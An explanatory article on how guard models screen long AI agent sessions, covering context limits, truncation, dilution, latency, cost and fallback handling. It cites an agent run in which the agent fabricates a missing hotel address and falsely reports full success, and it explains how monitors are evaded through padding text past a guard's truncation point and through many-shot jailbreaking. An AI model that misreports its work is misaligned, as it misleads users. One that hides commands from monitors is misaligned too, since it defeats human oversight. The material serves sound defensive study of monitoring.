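# Guard models on long agent sessions: limits of context length, latency and cost

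## What is a guard model, and why do agent sessions strain it?

A guard model is a classifier that screens what another AI system reads, writes or does. It is separate from the main model, which does the user's work. It takes in a piece of text or a proposed action and returns a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Companies use guards to catch harmful requests to chatbots and harmful answers from them, and more recently to screen agents, which can send emails, run code and spend money. Most guards in production are language models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled examples, as Ronchetti (2026) notes in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. These are small for language models, but every request still has to pass through a second model.

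In the simplest case, a guard model checks a single chat message, such as a question about getting into a neighbour's locked flat. The guard receives the message with a short description of the kinds of content the operator forbids, and returns one word. To check an answer, it receives the question and answer together. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early guard of this type, which Meta built for conversations between people and AI systems and tested on collections of short exchanges, including a set of 1,680 prompts from OpenAI. Later guards differ mostly in their output. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial". According to the comparison in *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safety policies for agents, WildGuard fills in three fields (whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful), while ShieldGemma produces a score from the relative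 weight of "yes" and "no".

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A tool call is a short structured text containing a function's name and some arguments. Suppose a user wants to compare a few hotels, and the agent calls a booking function with a hotel's name and two dates. The call is unsafe only because the user wanted a comparison and not a booking, and the evidence for that is earlier in the record. The call itself contains nothing offensive or illegal. This example is adapted from *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 agent runs for testing guards. In another case from the collection, which is harder to spot, an agent looks up hotel addresses in Miami, and one lookup returns an error instead of an address. The agent then reports that it has retrieved all the addresses and supplies a street and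 number for the missing one, in a final message that looks fine on its own.

So a guard on an agent needs context that a guard on a chatbot can often do without. The label also changes meaning. *RePolicy* instructs general-purpose models acting as judges to label the agent's behaviour, so a run that contains a malicious request or a web page with hidden commands still counts as safe if the agent refuses the request or ignores the commands.

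### Tokens, steps and sessions

Language models read text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once.

An agent works in steps. A step is usually one tool call and its result, and the result is added to the text that the model reads at the next step. A session is the whole run, from the user's first request to the end, and it may include further requests. The text record of a session is its transcript, which many papers call a trajectory. When a transcript outgrows the agent's context window, the software around the agent may replace the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction.

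Before answering or calling a tool, a reasoning model writes intermediate text called a reasoning trace. An operator may want a guard to read this too, but it isn't always readable from outside. For example, Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, log each session on the developer's machine but encrypt the reasoning text.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 agent sessions, of which 20 are unsafe, and flags 15 of the 20. Its recall, the share of unsafe sessions that it flags, is 75%. The 5 it missed are false negatives, meaning unsafe runs that went ahead unnoticed. The guard also flags 49 of the 980 safe sessions, a false positive rate of 5%. Although that rate is low, 49 of the 64 alerts to review are false alarms.

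Accuracy alone is misleading when few sessions are unsafe. If 2% of sessions are unsafe, a guard that labels every session "safe" is 98% accurate but has a recall of zero. Some papers therefore report recall separately for safe and unsafe sessions. Their "safe recall" is 100% minus the false positive rate. If a guard returns a score, the operator can adjust the threshold for flagging a session. A lower threshold catches more unsafe sessions but raises more false alarms.

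### How long the texts are

Guard developers have mostly worked with short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) lists the average lengths of texts in the standard benchmarks. Prompts average between 8 and 182 words depending on the collection, and responses between 60 and 272, apart from two newer sets with longer outputs. Some guards are designed for short inputs, including one examined by Ronchetti that was intended for 256 tokens or fewer. Reasoning traces can already be much longer. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that unsafe answers in one older benchmark fall almost entirely below 250 tokens, while unsafe reasoning traces run past 3,000.

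Runs in benchmarks made for agents are longer, but by less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues put the average run at 5.4 steps in R-Judge, an early agent benchmark, and at 9.0 in ATBench, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released with *AgentDoG* (2026). HINTBench, which was built to be long, averages 24.0. The test runs in *StepShield* (2026), a paper on how early a monitor catches a misbehaving agent, have between 3 and 20 steps.

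*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of real sessions, with about 4,300 collected from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median session had 15 steps that followed a tool result, and 25 tool calls. By that count, the typical session is no longer than a HINTBench run. But the mean was 74 steps and 101 tool calls, and the longest 1% of sessions had more than 1,100 steps. A few very long sessions contain a large share of all steps, so a guard that checks every step will spend much of its time on them.

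Other counts are consistent with this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with 2 million tool calls, or about 110 per session. These developers opted in to public logging, so they are early adopters and may not be typical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of its own tool, Claude Code. A typical session has about four exchanges with the user, and each prompt sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. That suggests about 40 actions per session, but the estimate is rough because it multiplies a typical value by a mean.

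The gap is much wider in tokens than in steps. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, the median step began with the model re-reading about 119,000 tokens of earlier material and added fewer than 900 tokens of new input. That is roughly three hundred times as much text as the longest average response among the standard guard benchmarks, which is 272 words. Almost a quarter of the Claude Code steps began with more than 256,000 tokens. These figures are calculated over steps rather than sessions, so long sessions weigh heavily in them. They also describe what the agent read, and a guard might be able to skip some of that. But about one session in ten was compacted at least once, and in those sessions the full transcript is longer than anything the agent read at one time.

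Most of the text in a long session comes from tools. When an agent opens a file or queries a database, the contents are added to the session record and stay there. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) reports an average of 14,319 tokens per tool result over 1,465 calls in production. It models a typical session as three user messages with eight tool calls each, so the results alone would come to about 344,000 tokens. The study assumes that the software gives the agent short digests instead, which reduces the total to about 70,000. Long sessions also occur outside coding. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on GitHub, the note-taking service Notion and the database PostgreSQL, and found that interactions often exceeded 100,000 tokens. They kept the three latest steps in full and summarised the rest.

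Agent transcripts differ from chat messages in their risks as well as their length. *AgentDoG* argues that the safety policies behind existing guards cover harmful content but miss risks specific to agents, such as a tool that returns corrupted data or an action the user never confirmed. *BraveGuard* (2026), a project that trains guards on computer-use sessions, reports that guards made for prompts and dialogue transfer poorly to long runs. A guard can therefore score badly on agent transcripts because the risks are unfamiliar, because the transcripts are long, or both, and it takes a controlled experiment to separate these causes.

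### Three limits

The first limit is the guard's context window, which may be smaller than the agent's. If a transcript exceeds it, the operator has to drop part of the text, split it or condense it, and any of these can remove the passage that mattered. Guards can also miss unsafe content in a transcript that fits. Chen and colleagues find that guards are more likely to miss a short unsafe passage when it sits inside a long harmless text, an effect known as dilution.

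Each guard call also adds a delay, because the guard has to process its input before it can return anything, and more input takes longer. In *StepShield*, a check by the language-model judge took 510 milliseconds when the judge read only the current step and 850 when it also read all the earlier ones, in runs of at most 20 steps. A guard takes longer still if it writes out its reasons before the label. In a chat, the user waits for the guard once per message, but an agent that makes 25 tool calls may wait 25 times, and the waits grow if the guard re-reads everything.

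Cost grows in a similar way, but faster. If every step adds the same amount of text and the guard reads the whole transcript at each step, it reads 55 steps' worth of text over 10 steps and 5,050 over 100. The total for n steps is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the reading. Agents also reread their own history. Zhu and colleagues estimate that rereading made up about 60% of the cost of their sessions, even with prompt caching, which means that providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text a model has already processed. A guard is a different model, so it cannot reuse the agent's stored computation and has to build up its own.

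Easing one of these limits tends to make another worse. If the guard reads the whole session, it has the evidence about what the user wanted, but the call is slower and more expensive, and the session may not fit in the context window. If it reads only the newest step, the call is fast and cheap, but the guard lets the hotel booking through. Splitting the transcript makes each piece fit and saves time because the pieces can be checked in parallel, but the operator pays for more calls, and the request and the booking may end up in different pieces. A smaller guard is faster and cheaper but will usually miss more. Checking only every tenth step saves about 90% of the calls but leaves nine out of ten steps unchecked.

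Human approval does not easily solve this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Blocking and background checks

How much the delay matters depends on when the check runs. A blocking check must finish before the agent can continue. In the hotel case, the software receives the label before the booking goes through and can refuse the call. A background check runs while the agent continues or after the session ends, so it doesn't delay the agent. But by the time an alert arrives, the booking already exists, and someone has to cancel it if that is still possible.

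The main argument for doing much of the checking in the background is that many actions can be undone. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated each call in isolation, often without information about the surrounding system. If it is close to right, an operator could reserve blocking checks for a small share of actions, provided that a method that uses little compute can identify them beforehand.

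Moving a check to the background means the agent no longer waits for it, but the limits of context length and cost remain. The guard still has to read the transcript, and someone still has to pay for that, although a single audit at the end reads the text once instead of at every step. Auditing a finished run is also a different task from blocking an action. HINTBench describes its task as auditing finished runs, not blocking failures or recovering from them as they happen. An auditor can use every tool result and the agent's closing report, while a blocking check has only the transcript so far and must decide before the action has a result.

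## What happens to text that does not fit in the guard's window?

Both blocking and background checks can involve transcripts longer than the guard can read. Some guards drop the excess and return a label as usual. Others return an error or mark the check as incomplete. An operator can react to an error, but can't tell from a "safe" label alone whether the guard read the whole session or only 1% of it.

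### Documented limits

Fast classifiers that detect prompt injection have the smallest windows. Prompt injections are commands that an attacker plants in a web page or document for a model to follow. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two such classifiers, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Both read 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

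Hosted services have larger limits, measured in different units. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, documentation from the 2024 preview of an Azure service, lists a limit of 10,000 characters per call for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for documents. Longer inputs produce an error. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, written for customers who use the service through TrueFoundry's software, also says that longer prompts fail unless the software splits them.

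Google Cloud's Model Armor service screens up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection and several kinds of harmful content. If the text exceeds this limit, a filter still reports any match it finds. If it finds none, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of the usual `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, with a note that the text exceeded the token limit.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails limits how much text it accepts per second. In 2024 the default was 25 "text units", or about 25,000 characters, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024). AWS advises developers to split longer text and send the pieces one after another, because the service may otherwise reject the request as excess traffic. AWS raised its quotas in 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025).

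The table compares these limits with a 60,000-token session, using Google's estimate of four characters per token. It also includes the text encoder inside kNNGuard, the guard that Ronchetti audited.

| Guard | Documented limit | Share of a 60,000-token session | Text above the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder in kNNGuard | 256 tokens | 0.4% | Silently cut | Ronchetti |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 0.9% | Developer should split it | Meta |
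| Azure Prompt Shields (2024 preview) | 10,000 characters for the prompt, 10,000 for documents | About 4% each | Error | Microsoft |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (2024 default) | 25,000 characters per second | About 10% per second | Throttling error | AWS |
| Google Model Armor, injection and harmful content | 65,536 tokens | All | Match if found, otherwise "skipped" | Google Cloud |
| Google Model Armor, sensitive data | 130,000 tokens | All | Match if found, otherwise "skipped" | Google Cloud |

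These numbers go out of date quickly. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the injection filter supported 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 in July 2025 and 65,536 from August 2026. An older version of the *Model Armor overview* warned that overlong text made detection less accurate, "but no error is returned". The July 2025 update introduced the "skipped" result for text over the limit.

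A guard may limit the number of links it scans as well as the number of tokens. Model Armor checks links for known malicious addresses, but it scans only the first 256 in a prompt or response, however short the text is. An agent could exceed that limit by reading a few web pages with many links.

A rate limit causes a different problem, because it delays or interrupts the guard's checks. At the 2024 default limit, a 60,000-token transcript would take about ten seconds to pass through Bedrock's guard, and developers on a team share the same quota. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a hypothetical team of 15 people using a coding agent. By default, the service checks streamed output every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function triggers 100 checks, and one function from each developer triggers 1,500. The team notices the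 problem because it sees throttling errors and code stops arriving halfway through. Bedrock users can also spot gaps in coverage directly, because each response includes both the number of characters the guard checked and the total it received, according to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* reference.

When operators run larger guards themselves, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard, what happens to text that does not fit depends partly on the surrounding software. A fine-tuned guard normally keeps the context window of the model it came from. With the same guard, one operator's software may trim a longer text before the guard receives it, while another's may reject the request.

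### Where the cut falls

Truncation means dropping the part of a text that exceeds the window. In an agent session, the user's request is near the start and the newest action is at the end, with mostly tool results between them. The position of the cut therefore determines which kind of evidence the guard loses.

A guard window of 8,192 tokens holds about 14% of a 60,000-token session, and a window of 512 tokens holds less than 1%. The share is slightly lower if the guard's own instructions, such as the list of forbidden content, take up room in the same window. If the only sign of trouble were one short passage at a random place in the session, the larger window would contain it about one time in seven.

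Many programs keep the start of the text and drop the rest, so the guard receives the user's request but not the action it is supposed to judge. Once the session outgrows the window, the guard receives the same 8,192 tokens at every step, so it will normally return the same label whatever the agent does.

Keeping the end of the text preserves the newest action but loses the user's request. The average tool result in the production data described earlier is longer than 8,192 tokens, so the window might hold only the proposed call and the second half of one result. In the hotel example, the guard would receive a list of hotels followed by a well-formed booking, with no indication that the user only wanted a comparison.

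A compromise is to keep both ends of the session and drop the middle. The guard would still catch the hotel booking, because the request and the call are both kept, but it would miss the invented address in Miami because the failed lookup was in the middle. Dropping the middle can also cause false alarms. For example, if the user wrote "go ahead and book the second one" halfway through, the guard would flag a booking that the user had approved.

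Attackers choose where to place their text. Someone who knows that a guard keeps only the first 512 tokens of each document can put a harmless 600-token introduction before the hidden command. The guard will miss the command, but the agent will read it because its window is much larger.

An operator can avoid some of this by choosing what to send to the guard. For coding agents, AWS recommends checking the user's new message, which it puts at about 200 characters, without resending the system prompt and earlier conversation. It also recommends checking code when the agent is about to save it to a file. This keeps nearly every check far below the limits in the table. It works for problems that show up in the text itself, such as a password left in the code, but not for an action that is wrong only because of something the user said an hour ago.

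### Truncation in kNNGuard

Ronchetti's November 2026 audit of kNNGuard measures some of what a guard loses when its input is cut short. kNNGuard stores 50 examples of allowed text and 50 of rejected text, and scores a new text by the examples it most resembles. It makes this comparison in two ways. One uses the internal activations of a language model that has read the whole text. The other uses a small encoder, which reads only the first 256 tokens and converts them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. If one score is clearly more confident, kNNGuard uses it. Otherwise, it blends the two.

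Ronchetti tested the guard on texts of up to 6,459 tokens. In one test it had to recognise harmful content. In the other it received a passage, a question and an answer, in that order, and had to detect answers that the passage didn't support. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the guard ranks a randomly chosen bad text above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

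The passage came before the question, so the question was often cut off before it reached the encoder. The question began after the cutoff in 61% to 66% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, depending on which of two language models' tokenizers was used to count them, and in all inputs above 1,000 tokens. The encoder was comparing passages without the answers it was meant to check, and it scored between 0.46 and 0.50 on the long inputs.

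The cut made the task impossible on long inputs, but this type of encoder couldn't do the task even when it could read the whole input. On short inputs that fit in full, it scored 0.51 to 0.52, hardly better than on long ones. Ronchetti also replaced it with an encoder that reads up to 32,768 tokens, and tried attaching the question and answer to every piece of the passage. The scores stayed near chance.

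For harmful content the result was almost the reverse. The encoder averaged 0.79 on long texts using only the first 256 tokens, while the comparison that used the whole text fell from 0.74 on short texts to 0.55 on long ones. Truncation did little damage because the harmful topic ran through the entire text. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens separately, all three did about equally well. The long-window encoder did slightly worse than the truncating one, 0.85 against 0.89, when both had longer stored examples to compare with.

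The whole-text comparison did poorly partly because all the stored examples were short, and a language model's activations shift as its input grows. Adding a separate set of long examples raised the score on long harmful texts from 0.55 to 0.72. Reading the activations at every 256th token, instead of only at the end, raised it further to 0.83. On unsupported answers, long examples raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.61, and the extra readings lowered it back to 0.56, probably because most of them came before the answer had appeared.

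The damage from truncation therefore depends on how the evidence is spread. If a user pursues an openly harmful project from the first message, almost any part of the transcript may reveal it. Many agent failures are more like the unsupported answers, because the guard has to compare two distant passages, such as a request and a later tool call. This is an extrapolation, since Ronchetti did not test agent transcripts. Even the longest texts in the audit were only about a tenth as long as the 60,000-token session in the example above.

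### When the check cannot be made

Software that detects that a transcript is too long can let the action run, refuse it, ask a person, or compact the session and check again. This choice will come up often. The median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded began with nearly twice as much text as Model Armor's injection filter accepts. Even with a 256,000-token window, an operator who sent the guard everything the agent had read would need a fallback for about a quarter of Claude Code steps.

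Letting the action run avoids an interruption but leaves the longest sessions unguarded. An attacker could trigger this by getting the agent to open a very long document. A programmer could also cause it by accident, by writing code that blocks an action only when Model Armor returns `MATCH_FOUND` and therefore allows it when the result is `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`.

Refusing an action that the guard can't check is safer than allowing it. AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models, refuses by default if Azure's guard fails or times out, according to its guide *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. The gateway splits long text into pieces of at most 10,000 characters, so length alone shouldn't cause a refusal. The operator can change the default, and the companion guide *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes the setting as a choice between strict enforcement and availability.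 If an outage causes the refusal, the agent usually has to wait only a short time. Waiting doesn't help when the transcript is too long, because it doesn't get shorter by itself. Every later action that needs a check will fail too, which leaves the agent stuck.

Asking a person lets the work continue if someone is there to answer, but in an overnight run there may be nobody. The person also has to judge an action whose justification may lie tens of thousands of tokens back, often with little more to go on than the proposed call. If one step in four needs approval, people will probably begin to approve without looking closely.

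Compacting the session into a summary lets the automatic check continue, but writing the summary takes an extra model call, and the agent has to wait for it. The guard then checks the action against the summary. If the summary omits the user's restriction or a command hidden in a web page, the guard no longer has that evidence, just as if it had been truncated.

### How Claude Code handles an overlong conversation

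In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. When a conversation is too long for this classifier, Claude Code uses a combination of refusal, compaction and human approval, according to Anthropic's error documentation for the product.

In the simplest case, the action doesn't run, and Claude receives a message that the action "was not reviewed". This wording distinguishes a missing check from a judgement that the action is unsafe. Claude Code then tries to compact the conversation. If that succeeds, the user doesn't have to do anything, and the guard has less text to read in later checks.

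If Claude Code can't compact the conversation on its own, the user in an interactive session gets an ordinary permission prompt for the action. In an unattended run there is normally no one to prompt, so the action doesn't run and the agent continues without it. A background subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the task, may get an error message that the transcript exceeded the classifier's context window, but the main run still continues.

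When Anthropic's servers perform the review, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict, and it stops the agent after ten responses in a row without one. An interactive user then sees a warning and can send another message, while an unattended run ends with an error. Timeouts and other failures can also count towards the ten. Retrying often resolves those, but an overlong conversation leads to the same denial until it is shortened.

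Anthropic added some of this only recently. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each unreviewed action without stopping, so an unattended agent could keep proposing actions and being denied. Before version 2.1.302, if the user was connected directly to Anthropic's API, Claude Code did not compact conversations that had grown too long for the server's check.

With each of these outcomes, an action left unreviewed because the conversation is too long runs only if someone approves it or a later check passes it. This interrupts the agent, which is most disruptive in long unattended runs. Refusal can also make these runs less safe, because an agent that has already moved a set of files may be unable to update the program that depends on them.

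## Does a longer context window solve the problem?

A context window that holds the whole session keeps failures from being lost to truncation, but the guard can still mislabel the full transcript. In controlled tests, most guards miss far more unsafe content when a lot of harmless text surrounds it, and a million-token window does not always prevent this.

### Short passages in long texts

*LongGuard* (Chen et al., August 2026) measures this effect with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which checks whether a model still finds a short item hidden in a long text. The items were prompts and responses from 17 standard guard benchmarks, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The surrounding text came from English Wikipedia. To make sure it was harmless, the researchers ran it through several guards and removed every piece that any guard flagged.

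The test used 30,400 texts of eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768 (about 44,000 tokens). Each text contained an item for the guard to judge, placed at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The correct label depends only on that item, so the guard should flag a text that contains a request for help with a burglary even if the other 30,000 words are about rivers and football clubs.

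The researchers tested 13 guards with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, can answer "controversial", so the researchers scored each twice, once counting that answer as unsafe (strict mode) and once as safe (loose mode). Across the resulting 15 sets of scores, recall fell between the shortest and longest texts by an average of 50 percentage points on unsafe texts, but by only 1.3 points on safe texts.

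The table shows seven of the guards. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often, at the longest length, the researchers' software could not read a guard's output as a label.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 6.5 |
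| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 | 0 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.1 | 36.9 | 16.9 | 86.3 | 54.1 | 36.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 | 39.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0 | 95.8 | 100 | 0 |

The differences between guards matter as much as the average. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard perform about equally well at 256 words, so a benchmark of short messages would not distinguish them. At 4,096 words, WildGuard catches 14% of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 81%. The most robust guard is also the largest, but size doesn't explain the ranking very well. PolyGuard is one of the smaller models and came second, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, fell from 56% to 7%.

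Some of the failures are formatting errors. At the longest length, almost 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not in the required label format. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a miss if the text was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe, which is why safe recall fell so steeply for WildGuard and Nemotron Guard V3. An operator could instead treat an unreadable output as a failed check and refuse the action, as Claude Code does when its classifier returns no verdict. WildGuard would then let through fewer unsafe texts than its recall of 0.1% suggests, but it would also block a lot of harmless work.

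Safe recall fell for the four guards with many unreadable outputs and rose in the other 11 sets of results, so the average changed little. It rose because those guards labelled more of both safe and unsafe texts "safe", not because they got better at recognising safe text. At the two longest lengths, ShieldGemma labelled every text "safe". An operator who monitors only false alarms would think the guard was improving as sessions got longer.

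### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes the text longer and also makes the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. A 50-word passage is 20% of a 250-word text but 0.16% of a 32,000-word text. A guard might fail because it handles all long inputs badly, or because the passage is such a small part of the input.

Chen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with a second set of 8,800 texts. They repeated the unsafe passage until it reached the required length, instead of adding filler, so a 50-word passage would appear 640 times in a 32,000-word text. These texts are just as long, but all of their content is unsafe. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% with repetition, compared with 76% to 25% with filler.

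Length without dilution therefore accounts for about 18 points of the 51-point loss, and dilution accounts for roughly two-thirds of it. The researchers attribute the 18 points to effects such as context window limits and models' difficulty with positions far into a text. A longer window or better training on long inputs could recover some of those points, but neither would change the share of the text that is unsafe.

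The split is only approximate, because repetition also places copies of the passage at the start and end of the text, where guards detect it most easily. But grouping the diluted texts by the share of unsafe words shows a similar pattern. Guards caught 74% of unsafe prompts and 84% of unsafe responses when the unsafe item made up at least half of the text, but 32% and 34% when it made up less than 0.5%.

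Agent sessions are usually at the low end of this range. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, roughly 119,000 tokens precede the median step. If a guard read all of them, a dangerous tool call of 50 tokens would make up 0.04% of its input.

The position of the unsafe passage matters more as the text grows. For prompts of 256 words, recall was about 7 points higher when the passage was at either end than when it was in between. At 16,384 words the gap was 31 points. For responses the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and the start was the best position at every length. This somewhat favors a blocking check on an agent, where the proposed action comes last in the transcript, over an audit of a finished session, where hours of ordinary work may follow the action. The advantage of the end was unreliable, though. Recall on items at the end of prompts fell from 55% at 16,384 words to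 31% at 32,768 words.

Some attacks defeat guards even when the harmful text isn't diluted by harmless text. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, then adds the real request. Nearly all of the text is harmful, which should make it easy to flag. Yet the average recall of six guards fell from 93% on prompts of about 4,000 words to 39% on the longest prompts, which ran to 58,000 words. One of the six, YuFeng-XGuard, produced unreadable output for 88% of these prompts because it continued the pattern of the examples instead of giving a label. One guard can account for at most 17 points of the 54-point drop, so other guards must also have missed more.

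### How dilution changes the label

Chen and colleagues examined the internal computations of six guards to find out why the label changes. A language model processes text in layers, and in most layers it computes, for each token, how much weight to give every earlier token. These weights, called attention, add up to 1 for each token, so extra weight on one passage leaves less for the rest. The researchers looked at the last token before the guard's answer, because the guard computes its label there.

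They divided the attention from that token between the unsafe passage, the filler and everything else, such as the guard's instructions. With filler, the share that went to the unsafe passage was 3 to 5 times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest, and most of the lost attention went to the filler. Over the same range, the passage's share of the words shrank 128-fold because its length was fixed. The guards therefore gave the unsafe passage more weight than its length would suggest, but not enough to make up for the volume of filler.

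Less attention on the passage affects the scores from which the guard chooses its answer. A guard gives a score to each possible next word, and the researchers measured the margin between the two labels:

margin = score of "unsafe" − score of "safe"

A guard answers "unsafe" when its margin, the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", is positive. Suppose a harmful request alone scores 6 for "unsafe" and 4 for "safe", a margin of 2. If added filler lowers the "unsafe" score to 4.5 and raises the "safe" score to 5, the margin becomes −0.5 and the guard answers "safe" to the same request. In the experiment, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank in all six guards, and in several of them the margin fell below zero for many texts. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, attention on it did not fall and the margins mostly did not shrink.

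These three measurements are also correlated after adjusting for length. Using averages for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths, the researchers found a correlation of 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. They describe this as consistent with a causal chain from attention to label, but not as proof of one, because an unmeasured factor could drive all three.

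Two further experiments on texts of 8,192 words or more come closer to testing cause. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the guard's own template, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead of the passage, the guards flagged only 24% of the texts. Shortening the input is therefore not enough, because the unsafe passage has to be kept. Since the guards flagged that 24% with no unsafe passage visible, some of their correct answers on long texts may also have little to do with the passage.

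The second experiment increased the attention on the unsafe passage directly. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and a small number of them account for much of the model's ability to find unsafe text. In the six guards, the most active 5% of heads carried between 28% and 52% of the attention on the passage. The researchers took the 5% of heads that singled out the passage most consistently and multiplied their attention on it by eight, which raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This supports the explanation, but the gain is small compared with the loss from dilution, so weak attention in those heads is probably only part of the cause.

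Since the margin shrinks gradually, an operator could try a lower flagging threshold for long texts. *LongGuard* tests each guard's normal decision, so its results don't show how many more false alarms this would cause. The operator could also split the text, which makes the unsafe content a larger share of one piece but causes more false alarms.

### From Wikipedia to real sessions

Agents rarely read 30,000 words of unrelated encyclopedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the same six guards with three other kinds of filler. Between 256 and 32,768 words, average recall fell from 84% to 49% with program code, from 69% to 27% with real conversations between users and chatbots, and from 72% to 39% with Chinese Wikipedia.

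Code harmed detection less than ordinary English text did. These six guards lost about 50 points with English Wikipedia in the main test, against 35 with code. One possible reason is that a harmful request in English stands out among lines of code. But contrast can't be the full explanation, because guards did 2 to 4 points better when the Wikipedia filler was on the same topic as the unsafe item than when it was random. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk.

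For a coding agent, the result with code is probably the better guide, but it may still be too optimistic. The unsafe items were plain-language chat messages, while an agent's dangerous action is often one line of code among thousands. The longest texts were also less than half as long as what the agent read at a typical step in the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded.

The bigger difference is that every unsafe item in *LongGuard* is unsafe by itself, so removing the filler can only help. In the hotel case, by contrast, a guard that looked only at the booking would have nothing to flag. But a real session that goes wrong often contains several signs of trouble, which gives a guard more than one chance to notice. Chen and colleagues list their synthetic texts as a limitation and call for tests on naturally occurring interactions.

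### General-purpose models on very long inputs

A general-purpose model can also work as a guard if given instructions on what to flag. Some of these models handle much longer inputs than those in *LongGuard*. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well three Gemini 2.5 models detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

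The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers made the long ones by adding whole GitHub repositories to harmful requests until the input was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They placed the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They made long harmless inputs in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged over 900,000 tokens.

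| Model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary requests | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer of the long attacks than of the short ones. This shows that a model can find a harmful request among nearly a million tokens of code. It doesn't show that the models work better on long inputs, because Kramár and colleagues used different harmful requests for the two sets, and the long set may contain more obvious ones.

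Flash Lite, the smallest and cheapest of the three, accepts the same long inputs but missed more than half of the attacks in them. Harder requests probably do not explain this, because the other two models did well on the same texts. Its false alarms did not increase, so the failure resembles the one in *LongGuard*, where the model tends to answer "safe" as the text gets longer. Comparing the sizes of the context windows would not reveal this difference between the models. The same study found that some activation probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal numbers, also fail on long inputs.

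The task was still easier in one way than checking an agent, because a request for help with an attack is a single explicit passage. In research from 2026, more capable frontier models used as classifiers also missed dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts.

### When a longer transcript helps

Longer agent transcripts can make a guard's task easier. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 records of agents calling tools. Average accuracy stayed roughly level for transcripts of up to 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. It was also higher for transcripts with 15 or more steps than for those with five.

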